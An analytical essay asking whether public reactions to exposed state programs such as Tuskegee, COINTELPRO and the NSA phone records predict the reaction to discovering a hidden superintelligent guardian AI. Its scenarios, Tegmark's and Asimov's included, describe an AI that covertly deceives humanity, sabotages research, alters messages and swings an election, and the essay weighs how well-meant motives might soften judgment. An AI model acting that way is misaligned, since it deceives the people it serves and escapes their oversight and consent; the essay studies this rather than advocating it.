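# How far exposed state secrets can predict the reaction to a hidden AI guardian

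## The hidden guardian and the argument from exposed state programs

A hidden guardian is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at every kind of intellectual work, that protects and steers humanity while concealing that it does so, or that it exists. This hypothetical idea comes from science fiction and from writing about the long-run future, where authors have mostly used it to ask whether people would be better off under such a system. Nobody has direct evidence of how people would react if they found out they had lived under a guardian for years. The closest evidence is the record of secret state programs that later became known, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study or the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The usual inference is that people would be furious at the guardian because they were furious at these programs, but the strength of that inference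 depends on what made them furious.

### Where the scenario comes from

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve ways the world might look after superintelligence arrives, or fails to. One of them, the "protector god," has an AI that knows nearly everything and can do nearly anything. It tries to make people happy, but only through interventions that leave them feeling in charge of their own lives, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke if it had existed in the 1930s. It could also avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, and give people ideas for useful inventions in their sleep.

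A protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen, because rescuing everyone would reveal its existence. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know of German submarine attacks in advance but act on only a fraction of them to keep their secret. People would also live with worse technology than the AI has, since it can pass on only what humans could plausibly have invented, and it might slow human science to keep its lead. Anyone who discovered the AI would therefore learn both that it had prevented some disasters and that it had allowed others.

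In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, as Conn (2017) summarizes it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, everybody knows that the AI runs society and most people approve, so there is no secret to discover. In his "gatekeeper" scenario, the AI's only job is to prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence. It may do this by covert sabotage, even by erasing researchers' memories of their progress, but it would not intervene to stop humanity from going extinct. The hidden guardian combines the gatekeeper's covert methods with the protector god's purpose. Tegmark lists the suffering and the poorer technology among the protector god's downsides, but he does not list discovery.

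Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) came closer to the question. In its last story, "The Evitable Conflict," set in 2052 according to Deseret News (2026), supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy and have ended famine and unemployment. Then a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a mercury mine loses output, and a steel company produces too much. Stephen Byerley, who coordinates the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines, and he plans to outlaw it. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines have worked out who threatens them and are causing the errors on purpose, just enough to remove those people from their posts. The canal engineer had protested that he followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Nobody believed him, but if Calvin is right,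 he was probably telling the truth.

Everyone in Asimov's story knows that the Machines exist, but the Machines conceal how far they steer humanity. Calvin thinks they hide this because knowing it would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. When Byerley had asked a Machine about the problem, it replied only that "the matter admits of no explanation." Byerley responds to Calvin's theory with "How horrible!" and she answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" The book ends a few lines later, so it shows only two people's conflicting reactions to what Calvin admits is still a guess.

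Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) collected answers from 14,866 people to questions that included which of the twelve futures they would prefer. But respondents who picked a guardian knew about it beforehand, while the people in the scenario were never offered the choice and have spent years believing something false about who was in charge. This difference is the main reason to turn to history, where people have discovered that somebody had been acting on them in secret.

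### The inference and its form

The argument from history is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. Here the source is the set of exposed state programs, the target is the guardian, and the further feature is the public's reaction. In both cases, a powerful actor hid what it was doing to people, never asked their consent, and then the secret came out.

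Arguments from analogy never guarantee their conclusions, and some support them only weakly. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but they had little to do with whether a planet has life.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the resemblances between two things by setting them side by side in columns. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table for considering whether there are humans on the moon. Earth and the moon are both spherical, and known similarities like this make up the positive analogy. Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, so the atmosphere belongs to the negative analogy, the set of known differences. Earth has humans,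 but the person making the table doesn't yet know whether the moon does. Features like this, present in the source (Earth) but neither confirmed nor ruled out in the target (the moon), form the neutral analogy. To argue by analogy is to pick a feature from the neutral analogy and conclude that the target probably has it too.

For the guardian the table looks like this.

| | Exposed state programs | Hidden guardian |
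|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Officials acted on people in secret and without consent; the secret came out | A superintelligent AI did the same; the secret came out |
| Negative analogy | Fallible human officials, whom a government could dismiss | A far more capable agent, which perhaps nobody can dismiss |
| Neutral analogy | Anger, distrust and the rest of the public's reaction | Unknown |

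A difference in the middle row weakens the argument only if it bears on whatever produces the predicted feature in the source. Other differences don't matter, however large they are. The moon's lack of atmosphere counts heavily against people living there because people breathe, but the moon's being grayer than Earth doesn't count against it at all. David Hume wrote that any departure from similarity weakens the evidence in proportion, which would wrongly make the moon's color count too.

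Hesse wrote this into her conditions for an acceptable argument. She required that the two things share some observable similarity, that the features within the source be causally related to one another, and that the features essential to those relations not be among the known differences. Later philosophers found her too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory, but he had no causal account linking those properties to the one he predicted. Nor can anyone tell which features are essential without knowing the argument's conclusion. Paul Bartha's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, keeps the core of Hesse's idea. One first spells out how the known features of the source connect to the predicted one, then identifies what that connection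 relies on and checks whether the target lacks any of it. If it does, the argument fails, and Bartha calls the gap a critical disanalogy.

A difference between two cases can also make the conclusion more likely. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars, which is also very cold. The argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes it harder for life to survive. Similarly, if compensation calmed people after the state programs were exposed, a guardian that paid nobody would face more anger than the record suggests. For each difference, we therefore need to ask whether it affects the cause of the reaction and whether it would make the reaction stronger or weaker.

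Whether the argument succeeds also depends on how much it has to prove. Philosophers distinguish showing that a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously from showing that it is probable. The historical cases easily show that the possibility of an angry reaction to a guardian deserves to be taken seriously. Showing that anger is likely, or estimating how strong it would be, requires some idea of what causes it.

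### The state programs

People who make the argument draw mostly on the same few cases.

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, in 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood," and did not offer them penicillin when it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, a whistleblower at the service, leaked documents to the reporter Jean Heller, whose story ran on July 25, 1972. The study ended nearly four months later, according to the Associated Press' *50th anniversary* (2022). A lawsuit followed, and eventually a presidential apology.

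Under MKUltra, which began in 1953, the CIA looked for ways to control human behavior and gave people LSD and other drugs without their knowledge. The agency's director ordered the files destroyed in 1973, but official inquiries uncovered the program in 1975. Senate hearings and tighter rules on human experiments followed.

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a campaign to infiltrate, discredit and disrupt political groups in the United States, including civil rights organizations. In 1971, burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed them to newspapers. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, investigated the conduct of the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and a court to approve wiretaps in foreign-intelligence cases.

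Gladio was the Italian branch of a group of secret networks that Western governments prepared during the Cold War to resist a Soviet occupation. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti acknowledged it in 1990, after a magistrate gained access to the archives. Several countries held parliamentary inquiries, and a long dispute followed over whether people in the network had links to right-wing terrorism.

The most recent standard case involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing, among much else, that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress voted to end it. Much of the agency's surveillance of foreigners continued.

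The concealer did not come forward freely in any of these cases. Andreotti came closest, but a magistrate was already reading the files. These are therefore all cases of exposure, in which a secret becomes known without the concealer's choice, rather than clean cases of disclosure, in which the concealer reveals it. They also all involve proven or alleged harm or lawbreaking, which makes it hard to tell how much people were reacting to the secrecy itself.

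### Five parts of a reaction

Saying that "people were furious" conflates several parts of a reaction, of which anger is only one. People may also lose trust, which can outlast the anger or occur without it, as when someone shrugs at the news but never believes the agency again. They may demand a remedy, such as compensation, an apology, punishment or new rules. They may try to end the program or remove those responsible from power. And they may change their own behavior, for instance by avoiding a clinic or watching what they say on the phone.

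The Associated Press (2017) describes an immediate public outcry over the Tuskegee study, and the government announced the end of the study that same autumn. But the Public Health Service, which had run the study, survived. In March 1973 the government's own advisory panel recommended that the survivors receive all necessary medical care from the Service, the agency that had deceived them for forty years.

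Remedies came one at a time, over decades. The men and their families sued in 1973 and settled the next year for $10 million. The CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* lists payments of $15,000 to the heirs of a man who had syphilis and $5,000 to the heirs of a man in the comparison group. Wives, widows and children joined the medical program in 1975. President Clinton formally apologized in 1997, 25 years after Heller's story, when most of the men had already died.

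Changes in trust and behavior are harder to date, and the evidence for them is weaker. Forty-five years after the Tuskegee study was exposed, the Associated Press wrote that people routinely cite it as a reason why some African Americans hesitate to join medical research or even to see a doctor. This shows what people cite, but it does not show how many stayed away because of Tuskegee and how many because of how doctors had treated them personally. Even so, trust was still on the program when the CDC marked the fiftieth anniversary of the study's end in 2022.

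A forecast of how people would react to the guardian has to treat anger, distrust and attempts to remove it separately. People might be enraged but not try to remove the guardian, because they see no way to do it. They might distrust everything it says and still want it to keep stopping pandemics. A feature of the guardian that reduces one part of the reaction could leave another unchanged or increase it.

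### Prediction and justification

The word "legitimacy" can refer either to whether people would accept a guardian or to whether they ought to, which causes confusion. In the descriptive sense, which Max Weber made standard in sociology, a ruler is legitimate if people accept it as entitled to rule. In the normative sense, which is the usual one in political philosophy, a ruler is legitimate if it is entitled to rule, whatever people think.

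The Tuskegee case gives little practice in telling the public's reaction apart from the ethical judgment, because the two agreed. The public was outraged, and the advisory panel charged with judging the study on its merits found it "ethically unjustified." With the guardian, the two could easily differ. A grateful public might accept a guardian that had no right to rule, or people might turn on one that could be reasonably defended. A philosopher who thinks domination, or living under a power one does not control, is wrong in itself can condemn the guardian and still expect most people to cheer it.

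Moral arguments have a place in the prediction because people get angry at what they believe to be wrong. For the forecast, it matters how many people hold the belief and how strongly, but not whether the belief is true.

### A worked case

The differences between the guardian and the state programs are easier to handle with a definite example. The following one is invented, numbers included.

A guardian has been hidden for fifteen years. In that time it has stopped two engineered pandemics and one nuclear launch by halting research, altering messages and swinging one election. Forty people lost their careers as a result, and one died. Then the public finds out, at a time the guardian did not choose.

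Most parts of the worked case have a precedent in fiction or futurism. The stalled research resembles the work of Tegmark's gatekeeper, the launch that never happened resembles his protector god's stroke of luck, and the forty careers recall Asimov's engineer. Asimov made his Machines easier to defend, though. Calvin insists that they never harm anyone more than minimally, and one of the men they push out finds another job at lower pay. In the worked case somebody is dead, and the guardian has to answer for it. The case includes an election so that the harm reaches beyond the forty-one people and their families who have a personal grievance. Everyone who voted in that country has learned that something other than their votes settled the result.

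Five differences between this guardian and the state programs might bear on the cause of the reaction. First, the guardian meant well toward the people it deceived, whereas the men at Tuskegee were useful to the researchers only as long as they stayed untreated. Officials in several of the other programs also believed they were protecting the public, which makes this contrast less sharp. Second, the guardian was competent and did what it set out to do, with the loss of forty-one people in fifteen years. Third, it has a record of preventing disasters, as far as anyone can show. Fourth, it cannot be removed, while a legislature could close a state program, dismiss the people in charge or cut off their money. Fifth, it can manage its own disclosure. Even if it did not choose the moment of discovery, it could have come forward earlier on its own terms, and it may have a large influence on what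 people learn next.

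## What the historical cases cannot separate

Even if historians knew everything about the exposed state programs, including what each citizen felt when the news broke, they could not say how much of the anger came from the concealment and how much from what officials had concealed. The two occurred together in nearly every case, so their effects cannot be told apart, a problem called confounding.

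### Five programs and a contrast

A sixth secret, Ultra, makes the problem easier to see. Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from German messages that codebreakers at Bletchley Park and elsewhere deciphered during the Second World War. British officials hid it from the public for almost thirty years after the war, until a book made it widely known in 1974. In the table below, "outsiders" means anyone without the authority to reveal the secret, so it includes leakers such as Buxtun and Snowden.

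| | Concealed | Harmed its own citizens | Broke the law | Failed at its aim | Officials removable | Exposed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee | Yes, from the subjects | Yes | Alleged; settled out of court | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| MKUltra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COINTELPRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, on paper | Yes |
| Gladio | Yes | Alleged | Disputed | Never tested | Yes | Partly |
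| NSA phone records | Yes | Privacy only | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Ultra | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Several of these entries are judgment calls. The Tuskegee researchers published their first findings in 1936. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) says the county health department and the Tuskegee Institute knew about the study. People in the town knew too, but the CDC says they took it for a special government health program. The researchers hid its real nature from the men, and the panel found no evidence that any of them had given informed consent. The panel also judged the results "disproportionately meager" relative to the risks, which is why the study counts as mostly a failure.

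The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counted 2,370 FBI-approved actions under the program, and FBI files listed at least four assaults as "results." Every FBI witness said the program's purpose was to prevent violence, but they disagreed about how well it had worked. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that officials "violated or ignored the law over long periods of time." The FBI formally answered to the Attorney General, but one former Attorney General testified that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped the program.

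Two of the columns are essentially the same for every case. Officials concealed all six activities, and a government always had the formal power to dismiss them. Because these entries don't vary, the cases provide no direct evidence about a concealer that people cannot remove. The entries for harm and lawbreaking do vary, but only Ultra has a clear "no" for both, and Ultra also succeeded, while the others failed or had doubtful results.

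### Dividing up the anger

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that public anger at each state program was 8 out of 10, and that it was the sum of three parts:

anger = concealment + harm + illegality = 8

Suppose the exposed programs all involved concealment, injuries and lawbreaking, and public anger at each came to 8. People may have cared only about the concealment, which would then account for all 8. Or they may have cared mostly about the injuries and lawbreaking, with concealment accounting for 1, injuries for 4 and lawbreaking for 3. Both splits fit the record perfectly. But for a guardian that only concealed, hurting nobody and breaking no law, the first predicts an anger of 8 and the second an anger of 1. Splits between these two predict everything in between. A hundred more programs with the same three features wouldn't help, because each would give the same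 equation.

Besides concealing what it did, the guardian in the worked case harmed forty-one people and swung an election, which would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose the public counts the illegality in full but the harm at only a quarter of its weight, because there were so few victims. The first division still predicts 8, while the second now predicts 5 (1 for concealment, 1 for harm and 3 for illegality), so the gap shrinks from seven points to three. If the public also counted the harm in full, both would predict 8 and the confounding would not affect the forecast. The argument from history is therefore stronger for a guardian that has harmed people than for a harmless one.

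Anger at harm and anger at concealment might not simply add up, either. The Church Committee contrasted secret intelligence work with abuses that the US government had committed openly, such as seizing thousands of "radical" immigrants for deportation in the 1920 Palmer Raids and incarcerating 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Those victims knew what was happening and could challenge it in court, whereas the target of a secret program might never suspect that the government had caused his misfortune. If this is why concealment angers people, concealment makes harm worse without being offensive in itself. People's anger might rate 2 for open harm, 8 for the same harm done in secret, and 0 for harmless concealment.

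Open abuses involve harm without secrecy, but comparing them with exposed secrets may not isolate the effect of secrecy. When the United States openly interned Japanese Americans, much of the public shared the officials' fears, so a weak early reaction could reflect those fears as easily as the openness. Demands for remedy can still succeed without a secret to uncover. Congress apologized to the surviving internees in 1988 and voted them $20,000 each, though this took more than forty years.

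Anger is also only one part of a reaction, and how much each cause contributed would have to be estimated separately for each part. Concealment might account for little of the anger but most of the distrust.

### What happened when Ultra came out

F. W. Winterbotham, who was in charge of distributing Ultra during the war, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, the historian Harold Deutsch said it had caused a more sweeping sensation than any earlier historical revelation. The public acclaimed the book. Historians found that they had been working without vital information and had sometimes repeated cover stories invented to fool the Germans. Deutsch thought some official historians might feel a little ridiculous.

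This reaction was strong but very different from the one to Tuskegee. Deutsch describes excitement, professional embarrassment and quarrels over accuracy, but mentions no campaign to punish the people who had kept the secret. The closest thing to a moral complaint in his account came from Americans who objected that the Western Allies had withheld Ultra from the Soviet Union.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who thought the secret should have lasted longer. Louis Tordella, in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a review from the CIA's files, complained that the book was full of errors and would prompt other countries to improve their codes. Tordella had been deputy director of the NSA, so he was unlikely to object to keeping the secret from the public. His review is better evidence of how intelligence officials felt than of how readers did.

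The disclosure of Ultra was also partly voluntary. Schaefer's *The Rush to Transparency* (2024) recounts that the British government acquiesced in Winterbotham's book and decided the same year to release the deciphered messages wholesale. The government had limited room to refuse, because other writers were close to publishing and the French officer Gustave Bertrand had told much of the story in a 1973 book, though English-speaking readers almost entirely ignored it. By the time researchers could read the first batch of messages, the historian Christopher Andrew, in *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal*, described the government as giving up on a secret that was no longer secret. Officials also stayed secretive about some things. When the codebreaker Gordon Welchman published technical details in 1982, Greenberg writes, pressure from the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, led his publishers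 to withdraw the book.

Suppose anger over Ultra was 1 on the invented scale, against 8 for the state programs. Concealment might add 1 point, with harm and illegality adding the other 7 in the state programs. But concealment could also add 8, with Ultra's advantages taking away 7: it had helped to win a popular war, its targets were enemy forces, and most of the events were thirty years old. Ultra shows that a public can learn of a large, long deception without becoming furious at the deceivers, but not which of these advantages a guardian would need to get the same treatment.

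Even Ultra attracted an accusation of harm. Winterbotham claimed that the name Coventry had appeared in a deciphered message on the afternoon of November 14, 1940, hours before German bombers struck the city. The story that Churchill abandoned Coventry to protect the secret comes from his book and two others, according to the International Churchill Society (2009). But the decrypts showed only that a major raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, was coming and gave no clue to the target, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). A theater in Coventry still staged a play about the accusation. A guardian could face the same accusation over every disaster it failed to stop in its fifteen years, and it would often have had the foreknowledge that Churchill lacked.

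### Which secrets come out

The known cases are also a biased sample of state secrets, because a harmful program gives its staff a reason to leak, its victims a reason to complain, and outsiders a reason to go looking. Peter Buxtun first objected to the Tuskegee study inside the Public Health Service in 1966, according to The Clinical Times. In 1969 a committee made up mostly of doctors concluded that continuing the study would still yield medical facts. Buxtun leaked the study after these internal channels had failed. The burglars who raided the FBI office in Media were looking for evidence that the bureau was suppressing dissent, as HeinOnline (2026) notes.

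Deutsch estimates that more than ten thousand people at or connected with Bletchley Park knew some part of the Ultra secret, which stayed secret for decades. They had patriotic and legal reasons to keep quiet, but they also had no victims to speak up for.

Suppose a country has 100 secret programs, 50 benign and 50 harmful. If 4% of the benign ones and 40% of the harmful ones are exposed, the public learns of 2 benign programs and 20 harmful ones. Harmful programs then make up 91% of the known cases, although they are only half of all the programs. These exposure rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without counting the programs that were never exposed.

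People may still judge the harmful programs correctly, and their anger at those 20 may be a good guide to how they would react to the other 30. But only two cases show how people react to benign secrets, and people may soon forget even those. Suppose 90% of harmful programs cause an uproar when they come out and benign ones never do. If all 100 programs became known, 45 would cause an uproar. Of the 22 that actually come out, 18 do, or 82%. If people remember only the uproars, every case they remember will have caused one, and any exposed secret will seem bound to cause fury.

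The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because the best-concealed abuses never enter it. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the ten worst of the 50 harmful programs never come out, while half of the other 40 do. That again gives 20 exposures and an overall rate of 40%, but the public knows about none of the worst ten. MKUltra, whose files were destroyed, nearly stayed hidden in this way. If programs like these did come out, the reaction might be stronger than anything on record.

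These biases don't cancel out, and their sizes are unknown. The first makes known secrets look more harmful than secrets in general, and the second makes known abuses look milder than abuses in general. The filter also works differently for a guardian, which has no employees who might expose it out of guilt. Some of its forty ruined researchers or officials might investigate what happened to them, but someone might equally discover it through an accident unrelated to any harm. Its discovery would then be little evidence of how harmful it had been, whereas the exposure of a state program is some evidence that the program was objectionable.

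### How far the cases reach

Even an unbiased sample of cases like these would cover only a narrow range. Four of the five are American and the other is Italian, and people in both countries could complain in newspapers, sue and vote. People living under a dictatorship might be just as angry but not show it, so these cases are a poor guide to behavior where protest is dangerous.

The programs also affected only part of the population. The Tuskegee study involved 600 men. According to the Church Committee, the CIA's mail-opening program built an index of nearly 1.5 million names over twenty years. That number is less than 1% of the U.S. population at the time. Most Americans who read about these activities were learning what officials had done to other people. The phone-records program reached far more people, but it collected only a list of calls from most of them.

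A guardian that steers humanity has acted on everyone, which might make people angrier because nobody could regard it as someone else's problem. It might also remove one source of the historical anger. The Tuskegee researchers chose Black men and the FBI chose political groups it disliked, so part of the injury may have been that the government singled these people out. None of the five programs both treated a whole population alike and intervened deeply in its affairs, so the cases cannot show which effect would be larger.

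After each exposure, people could also turn to another institution, such as a court or a legislative committee. Sometimes the investigators still depended on the agency they were investigating. The Church Committee found that an early Justice Department inquiry into COINTELPRO worked only from summaries the FBI had prepared. But Congress later got the documents and questioned the agents itself.

People who discovered a guardian might have no such second authority. In the worked case it had altered messages and swung an election, so they would have reason to wonder whether the courts and the legislature were still independent. The people who reacted to the historical cases mostly thought that some part of the government could restrain the rest. Without that belief, anger might turn into panic or resignation, and the state programs are little help in predicting which.

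### What a varied pattern can support

Someone defending the argument from history could reply that this demands too much, since people learn from history even though no two events differ in only one respect. The five programs had different purposes and victims, and they were exposed at different times over four decades. If such different secrets all led to anger and official inquiries, what they had in common is a plausible cause. John Stuart Mill called this way of finding causes the method of agreement.

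This reply is partly right, but a variety of cases helps only where competing theories disagree about how likely the reaction was. Suppose one theory holds that concealment is enough to cause fury, and another that it takes serious harm. If both give a 90% chance of fury over Tuskegee, the fury doesn't favor either. The same goes for MKUltra and COINTELPRO, so the three cases together don't favor either theory.

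The concealment and harm theories do make different predictions about the phone records. The concealment theory might still predict a 90% chance of fury, while the harm theory might predict only 30%, because there was no serious injury to point to. The outcry over Snowden's documents would then favor the concealment theory by three to one, but a third theory, that people resent lawbreaking, would also have predicted it. If the concealment theory predicts a 10% chance of a calm reaction to Ultra and the harm theory predicts 90%, the calm favors the harm theory by nine to one, or by less if victory and the passage of time help explain it. These percentages are invented, but they show that the two least typical cases provide most of the evidence for choosing between the theories.

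Part of the historical argument still holds. People in democracies have repeatedly reacted with anger and demands for remedy when concealment came with injury or lawbreaking, so the guardian in the worked case, which has a death and a stolen election to explain, should expect both. The phone records make it hard to argue that people get angry only when someone has been physically hurt, and Ultra makes it hard to argue that a long deception always turns them against the deceivers. But the cases don't support predicting a particular level of anger, or claiming that a guardian that had harmed no one and broken no law would face the same reaction as the FBI.

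Separating the causes requires changing one feature while leaving the rest alone, which history rarely does but an experiment can. A researcher could write eight versions of a story about a government program, covering every combination of concealment, harm and illegality being present or absent, and assign readers to versions at random. If readers rated their anger at 3 for a harmless secret and at 7 for the same secret with victims, the difference of 4 would come from the harm, since nothing else had changed. The political scientist Rachel Myrick used this approach in *Why So Secretive* because opinion polls that show Americans disliking covert action cannot hold its methods, costs and outcomes constant. Her experiments varied whether a foreign intervention was secret separately from whether it succeeded.

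## What changes if the guardian meant well

When people learn of a secret act, their anger usually depends partly on why they think someone did it. If the guardian acted out of concern for humanity, its defenders could argue that the anger at Tuskegee or COINTELPRO was a response to bad motives, and that a guardian with good motives would avoid most of it. Whether they were right would depend on how people infer motives and whether they would believe the guardian's were good.

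### From the act to the anger

Before people get angry about a secret they have discovered, they learn what happened, infer a motive, and judge. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) shows why the motive matters with an example of three drivers. One has been drinking and hits a tree, another has been drinking and accidentally kills a child, and a third sees a child in the road and kills it on purpose. Most people would punish each driver differently, even though the first two had the same intentions and the last two caused the same result, so people evidently weigh both intentions and results.

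People can't observe a motive directly, so they infer it from what the actor says, what he stood to gain, whom he hurt, and how he behaved when he thought nobody was looking. What the actor says counts for little here, because officials behind the state programs nearly always claimed to mean well. The FBI's witnesses said that COINTELPRO existed to prevent violence. Andreotti described Gladio as a defense against invasion, and officials defended the phone-records program as a way to catch terrorists. Even at Tuskegee, the doctors who voted in 1969 to continue the study thought it would still yield medical knowledge.

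Some of these officials were probably sincere, but many people didn't believe them because the records suggested otherwise. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself, which is hard to explain as violence prevention. The guardian would therefore be claiming good motives just as the state programs did. It would differ from them only if its motives were good and people came to believe that they were.

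A little arithmetic separates a claimed motive from a believed one. Let *d* be the amount by which a good motive reduces the anger of someone who is convinced of it, and *b* the share of the public that is convinced. Then

fall in average anger = *b* × *d*

On the invented ten-point scale, suppose everyone's anger starts at 8 and falls by 4 in people who are convinced the guardian meant well. If officials convince a tenth of the public, average anger falls only to 7.6. If the guardian convinces six people in ten, it falls to 5.6. In this formula, the guardian's actual motives affect anger only if they affect what people believe.

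Ultra probably had the highest *b*, since few British readers in 1974 doubted that the codebreakers had wanted to beat Germany. Those readers' calm fits the idea that people react less harshly to a concealer they believe meant well, but Ultra had other advantages that could also explain it. Experiments can better isolate the effect of believed motive.

### Lies that help the person deceived

Psychologists had long regarded deception as especially damaging to trust, but *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) pointed out that the liars in earlier experiments were usually also selfish. Those experiments confounded lying with selfishness, much as the state programs confound concealment with harm. A prosocial lie, as the paper defines it, benefits the person it misleads. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) had already found that people consider someone who tells such a lie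 more ethical than someone who tells the truth, even when the liar also profits.

In their 2015 experiments, a sender saw a coin land on heads and told a receiver how it had landed. If the receiver then guessed correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver got nothing. If the receiver guessed wrong, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver got $1. Most receivers believed the message, so a sender who lied was giving up 25 cents so that a stranger could have a dollar. The receivers, who were the participants, learned all this afterward. They then got another dollar, which they could keep or pass to the same sender. A passed dollar tripled, and the sender could return half or keep everything, so passing it was an act of trust.

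Among the 121 participants, 56% of those whose sender had lied passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose sender had told the truth. The participants who had been deceived knew it. They were not simply returning a favor, because people who had only watched a sender lie to somebody else also trusted the liar more often (39%) than the truth-teller (21%).

But the honest senders in these comparisons had also been selfish. To separate honesty from selfishness, Levine and Schweitzer reversed the payoffs for some senders, so that telling the truth was generous and lying was selfish. The table shows how many of the 312 participants trusted each kind of sender.

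| | Generous sender | Selfish sender |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 47% | 26% |
| Lied | 48% | 24% |

The sender's generosity nearly doubled trust, but lying made no measurable difference. On a questionnaire, the same participants rated liars slightly less trustworthy, at 3.05 out of 7 against 3.46. A larger experiment with 974 people added senders whose choice the participants never learned. Participants trusted 47% of these unknown senders, 69% of the generous ones and 25% of the selfish ones, so a good motive raised trust above the level for unknown senders.

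These results support the view that people dislike what usually accompanies deception more than the deception itself. The experiments measured trust among strangers with a dollar or two at stake, so they don't settle how much of the anger at the state programs came from each cause. But they do show that the two causes can be separated, which the historical cases could not show.

Levine and Schweitzer found an important limit in their last experiment. Passing money requires confidence that the other person is kind, while believing a statement requires confidence that the speaker is honest. They used a second game to measure confidence in honesty. One player states whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even, and can earn the most by lying successfully. The other player can rely on the statement, winning $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or can check it and take a guaranteed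 $1.

Participants first learned how their partner had behaved in four earlier rounds of the coin game. Some partners had lied every time to help the receiver, and others had told the truth every time at the receiver's expense. In the money-passing game, 57% trusted the helpful liar and 40% the truth-teller. In the jar game, 37% relied on the helpful liar and 57% on the truth-teller. In a pilot study where participants knew nothing about their partner, 31% relied on the statement. Participants thus believed helpful liars about as often as strangers, and truth-tellers considerably more often.

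### When the benefit is only the liar's guess

In the coin game, everyone could see that a dollar was better than nothing, but the benefit of a well-meant lie is seldom so clear in ordinary life. A colleague who praises a bad presentation may spare the speaker's feelings, but the speaker might have preferred criticism and a chance to improve. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies of such lies, with 2,260 participants. It defines a lie as paternalistic if the liar intends to benefit the other person but has to assume what that person's interests are. One of its examples is a government that hides a security threat to avoid a panic.

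Their first study reused the coin game, but the sender's pay no longer depended on the message. For some participants, the lie replaced one lottery ticket with two tickets for the same gamble, which is plainly better. For others, it replaced a 50% chance of $1 with a 25% chance of $2.25, or the reverse. People in an earlier test found these two gambles equally attractive, so a sender who lied was guessing which one the receiver would prefer.

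The 192 participants then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7. When the lie was plainly helpful, liars averaged 4.54 and truth-tellers 3.99, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when the sender had guessed, liars averaged 3.62 and truth-tellers 4.94.

Ruling out a selfish payoff did not make people accept that a liar meant well. In the second study, the researchers told participants that the sender would earn no bonus whatever happened. The lie determined whether the participant had a chance at a gift card for McDonald's or for Whole Foods. Participants rated the moral character of liars at 3.50 on average, compared with 5.26 for truth-tellers, and felt much less happy and grateful after a lie.

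Lupoli reports that people who discovered a paternalistic lie disapproved because they doubted the liar's good intentions, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought that the liar had misjudged what they wanted. They resented the lie even when it got them the outcome they preferred. Liars who explained their good intentions repaired only some of the damage. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, saying "I only meant to help" afterward did not improve the liar's moral standing.

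Ratings of 3.5 or 3.6 are only a little below the midpoint of the scale, so the participants disapproved of these liars only mildly. But the lies were about lottery tickets, and nobody in the experiments had believed a lie for fifteen years.

### Which kind of lie the guardian told

In the worked case, halting the research prevented the pandemics, and the guardian's deception helped only to the extent that the protection depended on it. This differs from the coin game, where the false message itself produced the dollar. So the prevented pandemics don't by themselves show that the deception was the plainly helpful kind, even though hardly anyone would have preferred the plague.

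The guardian probably had to deceive some of the people involved. It could hardly have stopped a nuclear launch by altering messages if the officers had known about the alterations. Hiding its existence from everyone else for fifteen years is harder to defend on those grounds. The guardian may have expected people to panic, interfere, or lose their sense of being in charge, which is roughly why Calvin thinks Asimov's Machines kept quiet. The general concealment was paternalistic because it relied on assumptions about what is good for people that the public never had a chance to confirm.

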